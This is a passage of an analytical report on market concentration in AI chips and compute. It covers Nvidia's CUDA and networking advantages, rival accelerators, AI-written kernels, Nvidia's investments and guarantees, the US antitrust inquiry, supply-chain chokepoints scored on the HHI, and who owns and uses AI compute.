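Microsoft also had a reason to accept the amendment. Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue were both due to end if the panel of experts verified AGI, and nobody knew when that might be. If Microsoft had put the chance of verification at 25 per cent a year, its exclusive rights would have had a 42 per cent chance of lasting another three years. The amendment removed that condition from the revenue share, which now runs to 2030 however capable OpenAI's models become.

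## Nvidia's early lead in AI chips and the entry of rivals

Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's models rested on a contract that the two companies could rewrite, whereas most of Nvidia's customers keep buying its accelerators even though no contract stops them from buying elsewhere. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 per cent. AMD, the closest rival that sells the same kind of chip, took in $8.5 billion from data centres in the three months to September, and part of that came from ordinary processors (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*).

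### How the lead formed

Nvidia first built GPUs to draw images in video games. Colouring millions of pixels means doing many small calculations at once, and so does training a neural network, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, let programmers run other kinds of calculations on its GPUs without having to express them as graphics operations. When AI researchers needed fast arithmetic, Nvidia already had the hardware and a way to program it.

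Programmers then built on CUDA for years, and it now has hundreds of specialised libraries of ready-made routines, including cuDNN, which contains the operations that neural networks use most. TechSpot's *A tiny London startup built a CUDA compiler* cites an estimate from Spectral Compute that CUDA accounts for about 80 per cent of the code in high-performance computing. Spectral Compute sells a tool for running CUDA code on other chips, so it benefits from a high number. Each new library saves work for the next user, and engineers who learn CUDA at one employer take the skill to another. These are the increasing returns of Arthur's model. Unlike the QWERTY layout, however, CUDA has an owner, and Nvidia's own tools compile CUDA code only for Nvidia's chips.

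Networking added to Nvidia's lead. A frontier model needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. In 2019 Nvidia agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, which made the cables, adapters and switches that large computing centres used. *Considering Nvidia's Partnerships Push in Bid for Dominance* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes the purchase as part of an expansion from chips into the whole data centre. Rivals now have to match whole systems as well as chips. AMD's Helios links 72 of its GPUs, and Google sells its Ironwood TPUs in pods of 9,216.

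Nvidia also releases a new design about once a year, which leaves rivals little time to sell a chip that matches the previous one. AMD's MI325X was comparable to Nvidia's H200, but by the time it shipped in volume, customers could already choose the newer B200, and demand was unexpectedly weak. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that AI chips fell from about half of AMD's data-centre revenue in late 2024 to about 30 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. US export controls on a chip that AMD had designed for China caused some of that drop. Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. The largest customers had it working in about a month, half the time its predecessor took.

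A rival with a better chip would still need a factory to make it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that all makers of advanced chips use the same manufacturer, which has limited annual output and gives each of them an allocation (Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026)). Nvidia has reserved supply early, raising its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $390 billion in October. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory orders.

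These orders can also increase supply, because a supplier with a guaranteed buyer can afford to expand, and Nvidia has offered to pay some suppliers in advance. But new factories take years to build, and until they open, AMD can't use the capacity that Nvidia has reserved.

### Moving a model to another chip

Most AI researchers never write CUDA. They write in PyTorch, a free programming framework, and PyTorch hands each operation to a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip itself. A kernel that multiplies two tables of numbers has to cut them into blocks that fit the chip's fast memory and keep every part of the chip busy. Good kernels for Nvidia's chips have existed for years. A developer that wants to use a different chip has three jobs to do:

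1. **Rewrite the low-level code.** Engineers replace each CUDA kernel, and each call to an Nvidia library, with an equivalent for the new chip. Where none exists, they write one.
2. **Retune.** The new chip has a different balance of arithmetic, memory and networking. Engineers must decide again how to divide the model among chips and how many requests to process together, and they must find the right values for many settings.
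3. **Retest.** They check that the model still gives the same quality of answers, since chips can round numbers differently, and that it stays fast and reliable with real users.

The speed of an AI chip depends heavily on how well its software is tuned. AMD reports that the latest version of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, on average ran models 3.3 times as fast as ROCm 7 on the same chips and trained them 2.4 times as fast (IT-Online, *AMD ROCm 10 adds AI-native developer experience*, 2026).

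Automatic tools do only part of the work of moving CUDA code to rival chips. AMD's HIPIFY converts the code but doesn't make full use of CUDA's lowest-level features. Intel's SYCLomatic converts about 90 per cent of the code and leaves the rest to the programmer. ZLUDA translates programs that are already compiled, which can slow them down. Spectral Compute's SCALE compiles the original CUDA code directly for AMD's chips. In the company's own benchmarks, the compiled code is in some cases almost six times as fast as code converted with HIPIFY.

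PyTorch shifts much of the rewriting from the customer to the chip's maker, which supplies kernels for the standard operations. AMD supports new PyTorch features from the day of release, according to Computer Weekly's *AMD pushes for open ecosystem to challenge Cuda dominance*. Google's TPUs now run PyTorch models natively, and Amazon has published TorchNeuron, which runs PyTorch programs on Trainium without rewriting. This support is enough for a company that uses standard operations and can accept ordinary speed. It helps the largest AI developers less, because they write many of their own kernels to get more performance from expensive machines.

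For large AI developers, a delay in getting models to run well on new chips can cost more than the engineers who do the work. If a developer buys $500 million of accelerators that will last five years, the chips lose $100 million of value a year. Taking nine months to make a model run well on them would cost the developer $75 million, while taking three days would cost less than $1 million. A firm that spends $2 million a year on computing and could cut that by 20 per cent by switching would save $400,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for a team of kernel engineers. This is one reason that the biggest buyers are the first to diversify their chip suppliers.

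### AI that writes kernels

In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its Claude Mythos Preview model had done the software work of moving to AMD's GPUs in about three days, a job that used to take six to 12 months. The model ported or wrote almost all the kernels, with "basically no human intervention". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* cites a footnote to the presentation, which says the three days covered one model on one AMD chip, the MI355X, and only prompt processing, the stage at which a model reads its input before it starts to reply. The result was "a useful level of performance", and Anthropic has not published a comparison with Nvidia's chips. Anthropic estimated the six to 12 months from earlier moves to new chips, not from timing the same job without the model.

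A JPMorgan report that month attributed the same two figures to an unnamed leading AI developer. This is probably Anthropic's claim again and shouldn't count as a second case. OpenAI's experience is better support. Philippe Tillet of OpenAI said in July that after AMD's Helios racks arrived, one engineer confirmed within a few days that everything worked. He was speaking at an AMD event, though, and OpenAI is a large AMD customer.

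AI tools for writing kernels have improved fast. In August 2025 AMD published an AI agent that wrote 19 of 30 test kernels correctly, averaging 0.92 times the speed of experts' versions. In July 2026 AMD's head of AI, Vamsi Boppana, said that some AI-written kernels beat the most carefully hand-tuned ones. In a talk reported by ITPro's *AMD expands its software stack with Rocm.ai* (2026), he also described a developer who had put 14,000 models through AMD's automatic tuning system.

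Nvidia can use the same tools. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April that AI already wrote many of Nvidia's kernels and that nobody knew its chips better than Nvidia did. He also called Anthropic's use of other accelerators "a unique instance, not a trend". His first argument is stronger, because AI tools could make Nvidia's chips faster while they make AMD's easier to adopt. But a buyer who leaves Nvidia needs only enough speed for the price, and AI-written kernels can help rival chips provide it even if Nvidia's remain faster. AI agents also need chips to test their code on, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that AMD's own engineers constantly lacked them.

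### Sixty per cent or ninety?

Between April and June 2026, Nvidia's chips made up 62.5 per cent of the computing power that the major chipmakers shipped, by the estimates of the research group Epoch AI. Google had 25.4 per cent, Amazon 4.6, AMD 4.1 and Huawei of China 3.2. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is therefore

62.5² + 25.4² + 4.6² + 4.1² + 3.2² ≈ 4,600

which is as concentrated as a market with 2.2 equal firms, and far above the US agencies' line of 1,800.

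Epoch measures a chip by the maximum number of 8-bit calculations it can do per second, relative to an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real speed also depends on memory, networking and software, and a chip may not be running until months after it ships. Most of Epoch's estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. If Google's true figure were 1.5 times the estimate, Nvidia's share would be 56 per cent and the concentration index about 4,270. If Google's estimate were 1.5 times too high, Nvidia's share would be 68 per cent and the index about 5,080. The market would be highly concentrated in either case.

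Other sources give Nvidia a much higher share. The New York Times put it at about 90 per cent of the chips in big AI projects, and the American radio programme Marketplace at 70 to 90 per cent. JPMorgan puts Nvidia's share of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025 at 83 per cent. Two differences in method can explain most of the gap.

Nvidia's measured share depends partly on whether the count includes chips that their makers keep. Until mid-2026, Google and Amazon used their accelerators themselves or rented them out, but did not sell them. Excluding those two companies raises Nvidia's share of Epoch's total from 62.5 to 89.5 per cent and the concentration index to about 8,070. The higher figures are the right measure for a buyer who wants to install chips in its own building. They leave out too much for a developer willing to rent; Anthropic, for example, has long rented Google's TPUs and Amazon's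 Trainium chips.

Nvidia's higher prices also make its share of spending larger than its share of computing power. You et al. cite an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, against more than $20,000 for an H100. The Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's computing power, so it costs about $6,000 per H100-equivalent. If all of Nvidia's computing power cost $20,000 per H100-equivalent and all its rivals' cost $6,000, a 62.5 per cent share of computing power would give Nvidia 85 per cent of spending.

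Nvidia's share by Epoch's measure has been at least 58 per cent in every quarter since the start of 2025, so the lower number doesn't mean that the company has recently lost a third of its market. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Marketplace that Nvidia's share had slipped in the past year or so.

### Big customers become competitors

Nvidia's gross margin of 75 per cent means that it sells its products for about four times their direct cost. A company that needs a few hundred accelerators has to pay this price, but one that needs a million can consider designing its own. If a design and its software cost $2 billion and each chip saves $10,000, the project pays for itself after 200,000 chips. Amazon had probably deployed two to three million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, about half of them in two data-centre sites built for Anthropic.

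Google has gone furthest. It designs the TPU's overall architecture, and the chip company Broadcom turns the design into a product and orders the chips from TSMC. In November 2025 The Decoder's *Google Cloud aims to capture ten percent of Nvidia's annual revenue* described Google's talks with Meta and others about putting TPUs in customers' own data centres. The first deliveries came in the second quarter of 2026. Google now rents TPUs through its cloud and sells them both directly and through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone (ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*). Analysts at Morgan Stanley expect TPU-related revenue of $84 billion in 2027. The tenth of Nvidia's revenue that Google Cloud aimed to capture would be about $46 billion a year at the rate of Nvidia's October 2026 quarter, though Nvidia expects its sales to grow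 by about 75 per cent in the next financial year.

Amazon plans to start selling Trainium chips to other companies in late 2027. Jassy said that a sale brings in money at once, while a chip kept in Amazon's cloud earns more in total over five or six years. Since Amazon's allocation from the manufacturer is limited, each chip it sells leaves one fewer for its cloud. Amazon will review the balance between sales and cloud use, probably every year.

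Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in July that Google would first allocate what it needed to compete in frontier AI. Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* notes that Google keeps most TPUs for its own use or to rent out. A developer that competes with Google's Gemini models therefore takes a risk by depending on TPUs, much as the regional telephone companies did when they bought equipment from AT&T. Nvidia and AMD have less of this conflict of interest because selling chips is their main business.

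AMD competes with Nvidia by selling a similar product for less. Its MI300X, a rival to the H100, sold for $10,000 to $15,000, about half the H100's price. Klemperer's model of switching costs predicts this kind of discount. If AI-written kernels make switching cheaper, AMD could offer a smaller discount or keep the same discount and win more customers.

### The next round of contracts

AI developers' announced contracts point to a less concentrated market than current shipments do. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan added up the leading developers' announced deals for machines due in 2026 or later, measured by the electrical power they will use. In the first version of his report, he put Nvidia's share at 39 per cent, according to NDTV Profit. In the revised version, he put it at 28 per cent, or 12.1 of about 44 gigawatts, according to Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026). Custom chips designed with Broadcom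 have 10 gigawatts, AMD's GPUs 8, Trainium 7, TPUs 6 and the chips of Cerebras, a smaller American company, 0.75.

| What the shares measure | Nvidia's share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power shipped, April to June 2026 | 62.5% | 4,600 | 2.2 |
| The same without Google and Amazon | 89.5% | 8,070 | 1.2 |
| Power in developers' announced deals, 2026 onwards | 28% | 2,060 | 4.9 |

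NDTV Profit compared the 39 per cent with a share of more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025. The earlier figure appears to be Nvidia's 83 per cent share of AI chip revenue, so the comparison doesn't show that its share fell. The deals cover only a few AI developers, the customers best able to use several kinds of chip, and leave out most of what the hyperscalers and smaller clouds buy. Developers may also cancel or delay them. The figures are still good evidence that the largest AI developers no longer plan to rely on one supplier. AMD's 8 gigawatts come from a 6-gigawatt deal with OpenAI and one of up to 2 gigawatts with Anthropic. Broadcom works on TPUs as well as the custom chips, so it could be involved in up to 16 gigawatts, more than Nvidia.

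The evidence on inference, the running of trained models, is mixed. Cembalest saw rivals catching up. He cited a SemiAnalysis test in which TPUs produced more text per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 chips at most speeds, though the test used a single open-weight model and depended on assumptions about cost. But in June, Chen (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training deeper into inference.

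Nvidia achieved some of this through deals with competitors. In late 2025 it paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the designs of Groq, whose chips answer queries quickly, and hired Groq's chief executive and other senior staff. It announced a chip based on Groq's technology the following March. Cerebras, which had offered its very large chips as an alternative to GPUs, became an Nvidia customer in December 2026. Nvidia's racks will process the prompts, Cerebras's machines will write the replies, and Nvidia's software will divide the work between them (24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA and Cerebras Strike a Multiyear Deal to Power Agentic AI Inference* (2026)). Nvidia now earns money on some of the inference that its rival sells. These reports don't give Nvidia's share of inference, so it is unclear whether its hold there has grown overall.

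### Paying customers to buy

Nvidia has not cut prices in response to its rivals, and it plans to revise them in its next financial year to recover higher component costs. When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to hold off custom chips, Colette Kress, its finance chief and then also interim chief executive, largely avoided the question. Demand still exceeds Nvidia's supply, so the company has little reason to offer every buyer a discount.

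Nvidia has invested in its customers. If a start-up buys $2 billion of chips at a gross margin of 75 per cent, Nvidia makes a gross profit of $1.5 billion. It can then invest $500 million in the start-up and still be $1 billion ahead if the shares become worthless. The investment works like a discount of up to 25 per cent for the start-up, while other customers still pay full price. A competitor with a 50 per cent margin would have only $500 million left after the same sale and investment.

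In 2025, AMD and Nvidia each offered Poolside, a company that builds programming agents, their latest chips and an investment to help pay for them. AMD offered $250 million. Nvidia offered $500 million up front and up to $1 billion if Poolside met fundraising targets, and Poolside chose Nvidia, according to *How Nvidia keeps its iron grip on the AI boom*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint. Nvidia also outbid AMD for the software start-up CentML, with an offer roughly twice as large.

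Nvidia's other main tool is guarantees. Smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, borrow heavily to buy GPUs, but lenders usually won't cover the full cost. Nvidia's investments fill part of the gap, and its promises to take over leases or buy unused capacity make lenders more willing to cover the rest (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). For example, Nvidia agreed to buy back up to $6.3 billion of chips if CoreWeave can't rent them out by 2032. In October 2026 its maximum exposure under guarantees was $118 billion, including $105 billion for a single Ohio campus that will serve OpenAI. It also owned stakes worth $109.7 billion in other companies (Asianet Newsable, *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains*, 2026).

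Kress rejects the criticism that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. She said in August that AI developers are growing faster than their balance sheets, and that lack of compute is holding them back more than lack of customers. By then Nvidia had invested or committed nearly $50 billion in frontier AI developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Brushes Off ‘Circular Financing’ Fears After Massive Sales Beat*. Her argument is plausible while chips are scarce. But the guarantees could fall due when demand for AI computing drops, when Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips.

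Nvidia's investments seem to keep out competitors more at weak customers, which have few other sources of money, than at strong ones. The investments do not explicitly require recipients to use Nvidia's chips, but the Wall Street Journal found some companies so dependent on Nvidia's support that they had in effect ruled out other suppliers. CoreWeave's executives had privately told other chip companies that they were reluctant to upset Nvidia, according to people who heard them. CoreWeave disputes this and says that it decides what to buy based on customer demand and performance. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken Nvidia's money while ordering gigawatts of its rivals' chips.

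Competitors have begun to copy the method. In June 2026 Apollo and Blackstone arranged $35 billion to finance Anthropic's lease of TPUs, and Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of it. Nvidia, by comparison, has said it would cover up to 25 per cent of a deal. According to Mint's *Wall Street pledged to mobilize $500 billion for Nvidia*, Huang was furious and summoned financiers to California to arrange something larger. The resulting plan, announced in August with six investment firms, aims to raise $500 billion for buyers of Nvidia's chips. By November the firms had not put up any money.

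### The Justice Department's investigation

The US Justice Department began investigating Nvidia's conduct during the Biden administration and has continued under President Trump. By late 2026 the inquiry had not led to a lawsuit, and it may never lead to one. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October, describes questions about acquisitions, investments, sales practices and pressure on customers. Nvidia declined to comment.

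One question is whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of its AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Under the Chicago argument, Nvidia would gain little from this, since it could charge more for the GPUs instead. But when chips are scarce and Nvidia doesn't raise prices enough to clear the queue, a place in the queue is valuable. A customer might accept a networking product it would otherwise reject in order to get GPUs sooner. Rival makers of networking equipment would then lose sales even if their products were better. To prove harm, the department would need evidence that customers bought these products to improve their GPU allocation. Many might have bought them anyway because the products work well together.

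The Groq deal raises a different problem. It did not go through the review an ordinary takeover would have faced, because Nvidia took a licence and hired Groq's leaders while Groq continued as a separate company. In September Bloomberg reported that the department was examining whether the companies had structured the deal to limit antitrust scrutiny (International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4%*). Nvidia argues that Groq's cloud business still runs independently, but that leaves open whether Groq, without its chief executive and senior staff, can still develop chips that compete with Nvidia's.

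The department has a clearer deadline for Nvidia's agreed $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing open-weight models. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the department must decide before then if it wants to prevent the deal from closing. Officials have asked whether Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals, for example by controlling an important channel for distributing AI. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips.

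## The suppliers behind the chips and the owners of compute

A developer that switches from Nvidia's accelerators to AMD's, Google's or Amazon's still gets chips from largely the same factories. TSMC makes the processors for all four companies and joins them to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The factories that make the most advanced chips all depend on ASML's scanners. Competition among designers can lower prices and let a buyer stop relying on Nvidia, but an earthquake that stopped TSMC's factories would cut off the supply of processors to all four companies.

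### Lithography, memory and packaging

Chip factories print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for older machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Carl Zeiss. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin mass production with EUV until 2019.

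Even ASML can't expand quickly. In an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expected ASML to make about 100 EUV scanners in 2030, with mirrors as a main constraint. He thought anyone who could persuade ASML to sell them a $400 million scanner could later resell it for more than $1 billion.

High prices should encourage suppliers to expand. Patel's host estimated that factories costing about $6 billion can make a gigawatt's worth of AI chips every year, and that AI companies earn about $100 billion a year from each gigawatt. Over five years, the first year's chips would earn money for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years, or $1.5 trillion. The estimate is rough, because an AI model worked out the cost of the tools, and data centres, power and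 research take much of the revenue. But the factories would still be worth building if the estimate were ten times too high. Patel agreed that supply would expand, but said that demand takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. AI developers don't buy the mirrors used in chipmaking scanners, and earlier in 2026 people at Zeiss, which makes them, had not expected to need enough for 100 scanners a year.

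High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Newer accelerators need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV scanners.

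Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into a working accelerator. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, puts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring, because conventional packaging can't make enough connections. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. This eased the shortage, but TSMC still did nearly all the work.

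Packaging limited the output of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Advanced processor wafers may be the next constraint, as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to a newer manufacturing process that other products also use.

AI chip designers compete with each other more directly for packaging and memory than for wafers. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers, by Epoch AI's estimates. Makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment buy most of the other wafers, so an AI chip designer that needs more can outbid them. Almost all the other buyers of packaging and memory are also AI chip designers, so until suppliers expand, one company can get more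 chips only by leaving fewer for another.

### Why a newcomer needs years

A new packaging company would handle parts worth far more than its own work. At the end of 2025, memory made up 63 per cent of what the four designers spent on chip components, packaging 15 per cent and processors 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI. If a newcomer charged a third less than TSMC, a designer's component costs would fall by 5 per cent. But if it also ruined one more package in ten, it would destroy memory and processors worth almost 8 per cent of those costs, so the designer would be better off with TSMC. The newcomer could learn to ruin fewer only by packaging more chips, and this need to learn by doing protects early leaders.

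US export controls have given Chinese companies a way around this problem by leaving them with customers who could not freely buy the best foreign chips. China's dependence on foreign AI chips fell from 90 per cent in 2021 to less than 60 per cent in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley. Huawei also says it can make nearly state-of-the-art chips without the most advanced machines, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). If so, it has found a substitute for ASML's scanner in some uses without building a rival one. The claim doesn't include how many usable chips the method produces or at what cost.

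### One index for every layer

Akimitsu scored each layer of the supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, using data available in July 2026. Concentration is mostly higher further up the supply chain, from AI models back to chipmaking machines and raw materials.

| Layer | Unit counted | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Firms | 10,000 | 1.0 |
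| Gallium production | Countries | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | Firms | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud services | Firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of AI models | Firms | 1,149 | 8.7 |

The packaging score is the square of TSMC's share, about 90 per cent. For memory, shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would give exactly 4,174. The shares come from market researchers, but an error of a few points would still leave memory highly concentrated, because no plausible split of a market among three firms scores below 3,333. The cloud score uses data from 2025, when the top three companies had 63 per cent of the market. They had 67 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), which means an index of at least 1,496 even if the three had equal shares. The cloud market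 includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI computing.

The figure for AI models is the weakest. It comes from one day's traffic, on 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. The largest company had 19 per cent of this traffic and every other company had less than 16. Concentration is probably lowest on OpenRouter because its users can already switch easily between models. The figure excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from a developer or through a cloud catalogue. It also measures activity, so a cheap model that handles many requests can outrank one that earns far more. The spending shares that Korinek and Vipra reported for the end of 2023 gave an index of at least 2,470.

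#### Counting countries

Akimitsu finds that frontier model releases are much more concentrated by country than by company. The concentration index for companies is about 490 for 2025. The index for countries rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because the United States and China produce almost all frontier models.

The increase since 2023 is real, but the latest point on that curve covers only 23 models, released up to July 2026, so one or two releases could move it by hundreds of points. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, and these shares alone give an index of about 4,040. Traffic on OpenRouter is also concentrated, with about 66 per cent going to Chinese open-weight models and 33 per cent to American developers.

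Akimitsu counts firms for models but countries for gallium, which exaggerates the difference between them. Several Chinese refiners competing on price would still count as one supplier. Among the layers scored by firm, however, the index still rises steeply from models and cloud services to memory, packaging and scanners.

Counting released models also gives a small developer's model the same weight as one trained on a giant cluster. In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, Marty and Warin (2025) instead examine who can train a frontier model, and find that this ability is overwhelmingly concentrated in a few firms and regions. They accept that efficient designs, such as those of China's DeepSeek, reduce the compute needed, but argue that having more data and machines is still an advantage.

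### Losing an input or paying more for it

Akimitsu concludes that the main danger from a chokepoint is losing access to an input rather than paying more for it. The clearest example is gallium, a metal that some chips contain in tiny amounts. China makes about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply.

The damage from a cut-off depends on how long it takes to find another source. Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, and Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. One assessment that Akimitsu cites found that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production without new mines. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material arrived. A new producer would also risk being undercut, so the obstacle is more commercial than geological. Replacing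 ASML would take far longer, however much a buyer was willing to pay.

The argument about price applies poorly to memory, because memory is the largest component cost of an AI chip. Suppose components make up the whole direct cost of an accelerator. Nvidia charges about four times its direct cost, so memory accounts for about 16 per cent of the price, and if memory prices doubled, Nvidia could recover the extra cost by charging 16 per cent more. A competitor with a 50 per cent margin would have to charge about 32 per cent more, and a hyperscaler that makes chips for its own use would pay 63 per cent more for components. Higher memory prices therefore hurt Nvidia's rivals more than Nvidia, even when they can all still buy memory.

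Akimitsu also argues that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated layers because they are foreign or state-owned. This is persuasive for Chinese refining but too strong for companies that sell to American customers. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and paid large fines. A bigger obstacle is that a company can be the only one able to make a product without breaking any rule. Antitrust authorities can punish a supplier for shutting out competitors, but as Akimitsu points out, a merger review can't create a second maker of EUV scanners.

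### Who owns the chips

The five American hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100 chips, most of it in its own TPUs. Meta had roughly 10 per cent. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

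If Google had 25 per cent and the other four companies shared 46 per cent equally, the concentration index for owners would be about 1,150, and any unequal split would raise it. Counted by country, the five American companies' combined share alone gives 71², or about 5,040. Ownership follows the same pattern as models, with moderate concentration among companies and very high concentration among countries. However, some of these American-owned chips are in data centres outside the United States.

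These are estimates, because the companies don't publish lists of their chips. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, then divides them among buyers. The five companies' combined share is fairly reliable because Nvidia discloses how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. The split among the five is less certain because it relies partly on analysts' figures from 2024, which Epoch adjusted using the companies' capital spending.

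The Chinese figure leaves out machines that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips. Counting the smuggled chips would not change it much. Researchers cited by Epoch AI estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which would add about half a percentage point if they were all H100s. In a newer estimate, from August 2026, Patel put China's share of new compute below 10 per cent.

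### Who uses them

A company can use more compute than anyone else while owning almost no chips, because chip owners may rent most of theirs out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. At the end of 2025, Google owned about three times as much computing power as OpenAI used. But around half of what Google uses for AI goes to its cloud business, and search and advertising take another large part, which left its AI lab, Google DeepMind, with about as much as OpenAI.

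Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the newest compute estimates for the five developers with the most compute, though the ranges are wide. Turning these estimates into shares also requires an estimate of how many chips were running worldwide. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million would have been running if installation took three months and 12 million if it took six.

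| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Likely range | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
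| All five | 6.13 | | 38% | 51% |

In May, Epoch had estimated OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent and the five companies' combined share at probably less than half. The newer figures agree on OpenAI. They put the combined share below half if chips took about three months to install, but at almost exactly half if they took six. The rest of the world's AI chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems and scientific or video models, among other things.

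The table also counts OpenAI and Anthropic differently. When Amazon or Google runs Anthropic's models for its own customers, Anthropic pays for the machines, so Epoch includes them. Microsoft pays for the machines it uses to sell OpenAI's models, so Epoch leaves those out. Including them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

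Renting lets compute move to whoever earns the most from it. In 2026 xAI, now SpaceXAI, rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one to Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, about half of all the compute xAI had used a few months earlier. xAI rented out the site even though it was competing with Anthropic to build frontier models.

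### Could two developers use most of the world's compute?

OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept up that pace from a combined share of 20 per cent. Each year their share would grow by a third:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

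It would reach 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. The same assumptions also determine how much of each year's new compute the two would take, and how fast everybody else's would grow:

| Year | Two developers' share of all compute | Their share of that year's new compute | Growth of everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 2.6 times |
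| 3 | 47% | 53% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 1.3 times |

For the first four years, everyone else's compute would still at least double every year, so other users might hardly notice the two developers pulling ahead. In the fifth year, their compute would grow by only 28 per cent.

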